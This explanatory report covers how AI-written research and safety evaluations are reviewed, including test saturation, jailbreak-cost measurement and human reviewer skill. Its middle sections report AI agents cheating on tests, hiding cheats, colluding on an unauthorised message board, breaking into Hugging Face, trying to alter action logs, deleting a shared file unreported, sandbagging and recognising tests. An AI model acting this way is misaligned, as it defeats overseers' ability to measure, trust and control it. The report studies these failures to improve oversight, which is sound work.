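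The AI and human reviewers made opposite kinds of mistakes, however. On papers from 2025, the AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in an earlier experiment accepted only 17% of the papers another committee had rejected. The AI reviewer rejected 17% of accepted papers, and the human reviewers rejected 52%. An AI reviewer that accepts half of the weak papers might save experts some reading, but it should not make the final decision.

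Passing peer review at a conference is weak evidence that an AI-written paper is sound, because conferences reject many sound papers and accept some faulty ones. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first one accepted. Conferences also don't ask reviewers to check every line. One of three papers by The AI Scientist scored high enough for a conference workshop in 2025, but people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

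Kirgis and colleagues used stricter reviewers in two case studies in mid-2026. In each, they gave an AI agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked researchers who had written the paper to grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. One paper was about controlling the personality traits that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

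Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and writing a script that could reproduce every result. The graders still clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The problem was the choice of experiments, so both papers would probably have passed a check that only reran their code.

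The agents took shortcuts at this point. They began with sensible ideas, tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent studying personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no method of that kind could. The grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 each.

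The agents also had to have their drafts reviewed by a separate copy of the AI, which saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the problems that the human graders later considered decisive, such as the hand-picked data, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Among the outside AI reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while two others were much more critical. Both agents gave too much weight to the favourable reviews and cited them in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer came closer to the human graders' judgments but was still too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the graders rejected outright.

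The agents' own reviewer rejected both papers, but this doesn't show that it can recognise bad research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. To test whether the reviewer can tell good work from bad, it would have to be given good papers as well, such as the original human papers, mixed in with the agents' papers and with the authors' names removed.

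Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, a small sample, because this kind of grading takes experts days. Expert review of this quality is the hardest kind to scale up. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same failures, but both companies have released stronger models since.

### The results safety approval depends on

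People who approve a model rely on claims such as "this training method reduces deception". No proof assistant can check that claim, because nobody has a formal definition of deception that covers everything people worry about. The tools from Eigner and colleagues also can't cover empirical claims that need checking against data.

In the earlier example of honesty training, false reports of success fell from 12% of test tasks to 5%. Rerunning the code would produce the same numbers even if near-copies of the test tasks had leaked into the training data. A replication with a clean test could expose the leak. But if the replication also found a drop to 5%, it would only confirm that the model makes fewer false reports on tasks of this kind.

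The claim is as ambiguous as "0.37", and a company could split it in the same way before testing it. It might mean any of these:

- The model makes fewer false statements on the company's tests.
- The model makes fewer false statements in ordinary use.
- The model is less likely to deceive people when it expects to get away with it.

A replication can check the claim about tests. Checking the claim about ordinary use requires records of real conversations and a reliable way to recognise false statements in them. Such statements are difficult to recognise when the user does not know the truth either. The claim about undetected deception could be false even if the other two are true. For example, the AuditBench models learned to stop revealing behaviours they still had.

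The measure may also be faulty. In the study of personality traits, a human grader called one of the agent's measures "weak and potentially circular", meaning that it might partly assume what it was supposed to show. A test of deception can have the same flaw. If a company trains a model on conversations in which an assistant admits to unfinished work, and then counts such admissions as honesty, the score will probably rise whether or not the model has become more honest in other ways. A replication using the same measure would repeat the mistake, and an AI reviewer might accept the measure because it is standard in the field.

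Researchers who study deception in AI models have no final test of their results, because a model that deceives successfully produces the same records as an honest one. A cryptographer, by comparison, can eventually try an attack on a real system and see whether it works. Deception researchers have to infer how a model behaves unobserved from how it behaves in tests, so the reliability of their conclusions depends on the quality of those tests.

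## Whether safety tests and red-teaming still show how a model behaves

All four positions on review depend on test results, which have become harder to interpret. Models now reach maximum scores, cheat, recognise when they are being tested, and sometimes help write the software that tests them.

### When models reach the top of the scale

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It then shows only the minimum they can do. If the hardest task takes a skilled person eight hours, a model that could do 80-hour tasks scores no better than one that can barely do eight-hour tasks.

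METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the time horizon of AI agents. This common measure of what agents can do is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and an expanded set with longer tasks was already nearly saturated.

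Tests of hacking skills have become outdated just as fast. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents from the red-teaming firm Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. It quotes Armadin co-founder David Slater, whose team now considers those tests "useless". Armadin has a commercial interest in saying so, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index also warned that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

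Harder tests are expensive. To learn how long a task takes people, METR has to pay specialists to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. More capable models need longer tasks, which cost more to time. Fifty 128-hour tasks, timed the same way, would take 12,800 hours, or 16 weeks for 20 specialists working full time. A company that finishes a model every two months would finish one or two more in that time.

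A company could decide in advance what to do when a test can no longer show that a model is below the danger level. The cautious rule would be to assume that the model has reached that level until other evidence shows it has not. Without a rule, the company is likely to rely on weaker evidence, as Anthropic did with its survey of 16 employees.

### When models cheat

METR (2026) could not measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated too much. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or doing something the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

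| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

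Other developers' models cheat too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

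| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a rate of 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two and never in the other 23. A company approving a model would need to know which. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how realistic they are.

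Testers can respond by treating a test as software that somebody will attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, identified eight recurring flaws in tests of AI agents and turned them into a checklist for test designers. NIST, the US standards agency, also advises evaluators to think about loopholes in their tasks. A checklist can't cover loopholes nobody has thought of, so testers still have to read the records of what the models did. They could also report a score for each way of counting cheats, as METR did, so that readers can see how much the choice changes the result.

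### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and some of them attacked another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on the test. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in the period METR studied, and about 700 took part in the attack.

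The attack grew out of joint efforts to fool the program that scored the test. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many also looked for ways to change or delete the records of their actions, because they wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They got some of these techniques to work in trials. Investigators depend on such records, so a company has to store them where the agents can't reach them.

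A hacking test can be more dangerous than ordinary use, because it gives many copies of a capable model a strong incentive to break into systems. Companies run these tests before deciding whether the model is safe. Outside testers face the same risk. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation.

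Dangerous tests therefore need their own approval step, as internal deployment does. Before the test starts, someone should check that the agents are isolated, and someone who can stop the test should watch it while it runs. Otherwise the company may learn of a break-in only from old records, as Anthropic did. Investigating afterwards is slow and expensive. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI, and their work did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

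Isolating agents from one another matters because cheating spreads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In a company where thousands of agents build on each other's work, a reviewer who catches a cheat should also remove it from the shared record.

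### When models recognise a test

A low cheating rate can mean that a model rarely cheats or that it recognises tests for cheating. peralice (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the model was told, in one added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

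peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one environment. But Gray Swan's figure of 4.1% for Fable 5.2 could partly reflect the same effect. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws, which suggests that it had not simply become honest.

An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it examined handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one shifted its success rate a lot, in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

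Suppose an agent told to repair a database finds a warning not to touch one of the tables. It may ignore the warning and finish the repair if it thinks the test is about technical skill, but it will stop if it thinks the test is about caution. The result depends on what the agent thinks the examiner wants, which may be irrelevant in real use. This may also explain why peralice's added line had such a strong effect, since it mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the test's purpose.

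Models can learn to recognise tests without companies training them to. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about tests during training meant to improve their abilities. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

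Testers usually check whether a model recognises a test by reading its written reasoning, so if it stops mentioning tests, they can't easily tell why. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that it was being tested, as Transformer reports in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it.

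By December, OpenAI was saying that its newer models could often detect tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder, OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring during internal use, and auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. Monitoring internal use is the most direct way around evaluation awareness, because the work is real. But it can begin only after the company has started to use the model, and it depends on monitors being able to follow what the model is doing. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors do this are weakening.

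OpenAI has also started to track the gap between tests and real use. Any company could do this for an important test by finding similar situations in its records of internal work and comparing how often the behavior occurs in each. It could then report how far off the test was for earlier models, though the error might differ for the next one.

### When the model helps to build its own test

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. They were short of time, and the newest model is often the best debugger available. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way.

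A model can bias a test even when it checks the results honestly. In an invented example, a model misleads the user in 100 of 1,000 test conversations. The scorer misses 20 of these but also wrongly flags 20 honest conversations, so it reports the correct total of 100. The staff ask the model to look for scoring errors among the flagged conversations, since a surprising failure is often a bug in the test. The model finds all 20 false alarms and corrects the scorer. Nobody checks the conversations that passed, so the 20 misleading ones among them remain uncounted. The reported rate falls from 10% to 8%, although every correction was right and the model's behaviour has not changed.

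The remedy is to check a random sample of passes as well as failures. Testers could also keep a set of conversations that people have already judged, including some deceptive ones, and run the scorer on it after every change to the scorer's code. This would expose many accidental errors and some sabotage. It would be less effective against a model that noticed a bug in its own favour and did not report it, because the code would not change.

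A company could avoid some of the risk by having an older model, or another developer's model, work on the scorer. That model might be worse at the job and share the newer model's blind spots, but it would have less to gain. The company could also record which parts of a test the tested model wrote, so that reviewers know which parts to check.

### What it costs to break a safeguard

Red-teamers usually report the jailbreaks they find, and how many they find depends on how hard they look. If a company fixes all ten jailbreaks on a list and then finds ten new ones in its next model, it cannot tell from the lists whether its safeguards improved.

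In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much it costs to find a reliable jailbreak. They tested safeguards meant to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of these areas.

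Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. Of these, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5, so an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average to find one. Multiplying the number of attempts by the cost of each gives a rough price for finding one, which the researchers corrected for combinations that were too similar. They also tried 500 combinations that experts had put together.

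| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two prices are statistical minimums. By the formula for random audits, if 1,000 attempts all fail, it is unlikely that more than about 0.3% of the combinations work, but some may still work.

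A price can be compared across releases because the attacks, the definition of success and the unit stay the same. Grok 4.5, for instance, had none of the ten universal biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but the same tests found about as many jailbreaks as before, or more, in every other area. A list of fixed failures would have shown only the improvement. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described a case where measuring effort revealed progress instead. Red-teamers broke every system they tried, but the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, a 42-fold increase that a simple verdict of "broken" would have missed. Automated attacks are also quick to repeat, which suits a company that releases models often.

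However, the price applies only to FAR.AI's own set of attacks, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The set leaves out potentially more powerful methods that adapt to the model's answers, and experts found jailbreaks far more easily than the random search did. A developer could also train its model to resist this set and raise the price without making the model much safer.

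FAR.AI plans to update its attacks as new ones appear, which will make old and new prices harder to compare. It could solve this by running both the old and new attacks on at least one older model. The cost of using AI models also changes, so it would help to report the number of attempts alongside the price. The measure covers only misuse by people, and a model that nobody can jailbreak might still cheat or sabotage its developer's research.

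### What imperfect tests can still rule out

METR could not give GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon, but it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Several rough measurements can together rule out an extreme possibility, which is often enough to make a decision about release. However, OpenAI supplied the other scores, and a past trend is a poorer guide when progress is speeding up.

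Bad results are also more trustworthy than good ones. A safeguard that an attacker can break for $58 is inadequate, whether or not the model detected that it was being tested. A model that fails a task even after cheating probably can't do it, as long as it was trying, but that is no longer safe to assume after GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research. Companies can still use tests to reject a model or to find where its safeguards need work, but they need more than a good score to approve a model.

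METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because the model's cheating and concealment were obvious enough for OpenAI to notice. OpenAI would therefore probably notice worse behaviour too. But METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that the model is more honest or that it is more careful not to get caught. METR thinks that finding out which requires deep access to the company's internal systems. With that access, an examiner could look for cheating in the model's ordinary work, where there is no test for it to recognise, and see whether the rate is still below 1%.

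## How many errors a review process must catch

No check catches every error, whether people or AI do the checking, so a company has to decide how many it can afford to miss. The number of errors that get past review is

volume × error rate × miss rate.

It therefore rises with output even if the work and the reviewers are as good as before.

In the backlog example, engineers went from 80 code changes a day to 640. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious error and reviewers catch 87% of those. At 80 changes a day, four are bad and one gets through about every two days. At 640, 32 are bad and about four get through every day, even if the company hires enough reviewers to read everything with the same care. To let through no more errors than before, the reviewers have to cut their miss rate from 13% to an eighth of that, about 1.6%, which means catching about 98.4% of errors.

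The target also depends on how many errors AI makes per change. If it makes half as many as people did, reviewers need to catch 96.8% of them, and if it makes twice as many, they need to catch 99.2%. Adding a second check as good as the first would raise the total caught to 98.3%, but only if the two checks don't tend to miss the same errors.

Whether to keep the total constant depends on how much harm each error can do. A company that sells eight times as much software may accept eight times as many cosmetic bugs. But a single error that hides dangerous behaviour in a model can do lasting harm, no matter how much good work is done alongside it. The total number of such errors therefore matters, and if models have become more dangerous, even the old total may be too high.

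### What a standard has to specify

A reviewer can catch nearly all errors and still miss most of the serious ones. Suppose a company's work contains 980 trivial errors and 20 serious ones. A reviewer who catches all the trivial errors and four of the serious ones has caught 98.4% of the total but only 20% of the serious errors. A useful standard therefore sets a minimum detection rate for each kind of error that matters, with higher rates for errors that would do more harm.

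It also needs a limit on false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Most checkers can catch more errors by rejecting work more readily, but they then reject more good work too. In the standard statistical model of detection, suspicion scores for good and bad work form two equally wide, overlapping bell curves, and the checker rejects anything above a cutoff. In this model, a checker that catches 87% of errors with 5% false alarms can reach 98.4% by lowering the cutoff, but it will then flag about 26% of good changes. In the backlog example that is 160 false alarms a day, more than the 100 changes the ten reviewers can read, so the company would need a better checker.

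How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the purpose. A company checking a safety claim can accept more of them than one using OSVerify to look for discoveries. Here are two invented standards:

| | Product code | Evidence for a release decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | A bug that crashes the program | Test tasks leaked into the training data |
| Severity | Engineers can undo the change within an hour | Could lead to the approval of a dangerous model |
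| Detection rate | At least 95% | At least 99% |
| False alarms | At most 5% of good changes | At most 20% of sound analyses |
| Proof | 59 planted errors, none missed | 299 planted errors, none missed |

### Proving a detection rate with planted errors

A company can estimate its miss rate by planting errors before a review and counting how many the reviewers miss. It can't work out the rate from ordinary reviews, because it doesn't know which errors were missed.

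If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, they catch *n* planted errors in a row with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. When this probability is below 5%, a perfect score is good evidence that the miss rate is lower than *m*. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for *m* gives approximately 3/*n*. If reviewers catch all 100 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1%, the company needs about 300 planted errors with no misses.

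Even one miss makes the proof more expensive:

| Planted errors missed | Needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company has to decide how many errors to plant before the test begins. If it can keep adding more until the figures look good, it no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

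Good reviewers can fail such a test. A team that misses only 0.5% of errors has a 22% chance of catching 300 in a row. To have about a three-in-four chance, it needs a miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% it is trying to prove.

Planting 300 errors also takes time. If the company plants one error in every 20 changes, so that reviewers don't come to expect them, it needs 6,000 changes. Ten reviewers who together check 100 changes a day would take 60 working days, or about three months. An AI reviewer could check them much faster, though it might recognise that it is being tested. In both cases, somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and, before they do harm, remove any that reviewers miss.

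### Why planted errors may be too easy

People who plant errors to test reviewers can plant only the kinds they think of. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest planting a leak between training and test data, an unsuitable statistical test or a wrong sign in analyses that experts have verified. They point out that the results apply only to those kinds of error. For example, a reviewer who finds every wrong sign may still accept an experiment that measures the wrong thing.

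A planted error may also fit badly with the work around it. If someone changes one line of finished code, the rest stays correct, and a reviewer may notice the contradiction. But when an AI agent misunderstands a task, it may write code, tests and a summary that all share the misunderstanding, so nothing looks out of place.

A company can use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain after review, but the estimate depends on reviewers finding both kinds at the same rate. Suppose reviewers find 90 of 100 planted errors and 45 real ones in the same work. If they also found 90% of the real errors, there were about 50 and five remain. If they found only 60%, there were 75 and 30 remain. The company can't tell from the planted errors which is true.

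One remedy is to test reviewers on real errors that the company discovered late, by giving the original work to reviewers who haven't seen it. Those errors are probably harder to catch than average, since they escaped review the first time. The detection rate for ordinary errors of the same kind should lie between the rates for these errors and for planted ones.

### Learning from errors found later

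To have a supply of such errors, a company has to keep track of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this through "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". The company randomly samples AI-written code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from the monitoring of training runs. For each item, it records what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with the review, which defects people found, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, before use or afterwards. It then reports the share of items with defects and the time until discovery, grouped by severity.

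The longer a mistake goes undiscovered, the further it can spread. If serious defects take four months to surface and the company finishes a model every two months, it will have built two more models before it learns of a flaw in the first.

Defect figures are easy to misread. By December, people have had eleven months to find defects in code from January but only one month to find them in code from November, so the newer code will look cleaner. A fair comparison would count only the defects found within, say, a month of the code being written. Managers may also send the riskiest changes for the closest review, so the most closely reviewed code could have the most defects. The company could measure how much review helps by giving an extra review to some changes chosen at random.

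Chan and colleagues note that reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a research result, and that a flaw may emerge long after publication. Existing checks may also be better at finding human errors than AI errors, which would make AI work look better than it is. This one takes the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

Bodkin and colleagues object that such records lag behind events and don't make clear when a company must act. The delay is unavoidable, but a company could set that threshold itself. It could decide, for instance, that if two serious defects of the same kind turn up within a quarter, after use, it will stop relying on the check that should have caught them until that check passes a new test.

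### Whether people keep the skill to check

A company might rely mainly on an AI checker to meet its detection standard and count on staff to take over if the checker fails. The checker might go offline, or a new model might write code so different that the checker no longer works on it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of Redwood Research built a mathematical model of whether people would still have the skill to take over.

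In the model, an organisation decides in each period how much routine work to keep for human practice and how much training to pay for. Without either, skill fades by 15% per period. The organisation foresees this, pays for all the harm from missed errors and minimises its total expected costs. Gan and Gan compare three checkers of different quality, each of which works well for a long period and then fails. False alarms stay at 5%.

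| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught five periods later | Caught ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with illustrative settings, not from measurements of any organisation. With the best checker, the organisation would comfortably meet the 98.4% standard until the checker failed. If 32 bad changes arrived each day, one would get through every four or five days while the checker worked, and about 25 would get through each day when it first failed. With the weakest checker, the number getting through would rise from about four a day to eight when the checker failed.

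When a checker already catches nearly everything, a more skilled person adds little, so practice and training are no longer worth their cost. The organisation cuts practice first because the first units of training are cheaper. This happens without anyone being careless. The organisation with the best checker still misses the fewest errors overall, at 8.8% in the long run compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest.

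An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. AI companies may well be in this position, since much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

A company could instead set a minimum share of errors that its people must be able to catch without help. In the model, a 50% minimum adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because their users already keep that much skill, and adds about 15% with the best one. That increase seems modest, but it depends on the model's settings. The main result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools make an expert more useful, and a company with such a tool would have more reason to keep its experts in practice.

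### How much skill to hold in reserve

Training that starts after the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1 to meet the standard, lose 10% of their skill in each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To be at 1 in the last of those periods, they have to start at

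1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

The company therefore needs 37% more skill than the standard requires. If training took eight periods to help, the company would need about 2.09 times the required level (1 / 0.9⁷).

The reserve can be smaller if trainees are about to finish, if the company can bring in outside experts quickly, or if checking by hand during the failure restores people's skill. The company may need no reserve if it stops the affected work until the checker is running again.

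The company can also tell reviewers to be more suspicious during a failure. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors caught at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation with the best checker, and from 50.0% to 78.9% for the middle one. At 640 changes a day, the company would hold up about 122 good changes instead of 30. These figures assume that people can read every change. If ten reviewers can read only 100 of the 640, they will miss most of the errors however skilled or suspicious they are.

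To measure how much skill people retain, Gan and Gan propose testing the same people with and without the checker, on a mix of new sound and flawed cases. The checker should also be tested alone. A fall in its score on recent work would reveal a failure nobody had noticed. If people using the checker do worse than expected from the separate scores, they may be deferring to it too much. A test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases can detect a large shortage of skill but is too small to detect a decline over a single period.

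### Does the skill really fade?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. In procedures without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains that this may not be a loss of skill, because the study was observational, covered only 19 doctors and compared somewhat different groups of patients. The study's researchers adjusted for known differences but did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect how often they found adenomas.

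That study was the only one in which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Two other studies found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI had not helped these doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, also found no decline in detection without AI. Only half of the centre's examination rooms had the AI, so its doctors probably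 kept practising without it.

The colonoscopy studies are therefore inconclusive, and none of them followed doctors who had worked only with AI for years. A reviewer who stops reading code loses much more practice than these doctors did. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 pilots in which recent flying practice predicted manual skill better than total experience did.

### What other professions require

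US aviation rules require airline pilots to have recent practice, even without proof that their skills have faded. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule, a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in a good simulator, within the past 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure.

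Nuclear reactor operators face stricter rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires them to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. If they don't, they need 40 supervised hours before they can return. They also take an operating test every year and practise emergencies such as a loss of coolant, on a simulator if necessary.

An AI company could copy this structure. Each reviewer would check a minimum number of changes without AI every quarter, take a yearly test with planted errors, and work under supervision after a lapse. The company would also have to record this practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator could not tell how often pilots did so.

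Code review has no equivalent of the requirement that pilots make three landings in 90 days, so a company can't reuse those numbers. Gan and Gan would set the company's requirements by working backwards from the detection rate it needs. Emergency drills are also harder to copy, because reactor operators can practise for a loss of coolant year after year, while each new AI model may make different mistakes. A company would have to keep updating its planted errors from its defect records.

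Medicine does have a numerical target. According to Zhou, US doctors should find an adenoma in 35% of the patients they examine. Nobody knows how many adenomas doctors miss, so this figure can't show what share they catch, but a doctor who finds far fewer than colleagues with similar patients is probably missing some. A company could compare code reviewers the same way if it assigned changes to them at random. A fixed target would not work for code, because the share of bad changes can shift whenever a new model starts writing the code.

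Banks have long had to check mathematical models that they didn't fully trust, such as those that estimate losses on loans. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, recommends "effective challenge" by experts with the knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, and check it more thoroughly when more depends on it. They should also look for risks that several models share because they rely on the same assumptions or data. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should limit the model's use or monitor it closely. All of this advice would also suit an AI company.

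The part of the guidance about comparing a model's predictions with what later happened would be less useful for AI companies. Banks have plenty of loans to learn from. An AI company can make this comparison for ordinary bugs, but it has no record of catastrophes against which to check a claim that its model will not cause one.

The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to decide for themselves which controls such systems need. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about these systems. Even banking, which has had written guidance on checking models for fifteen years, does not yet have a standard for them.
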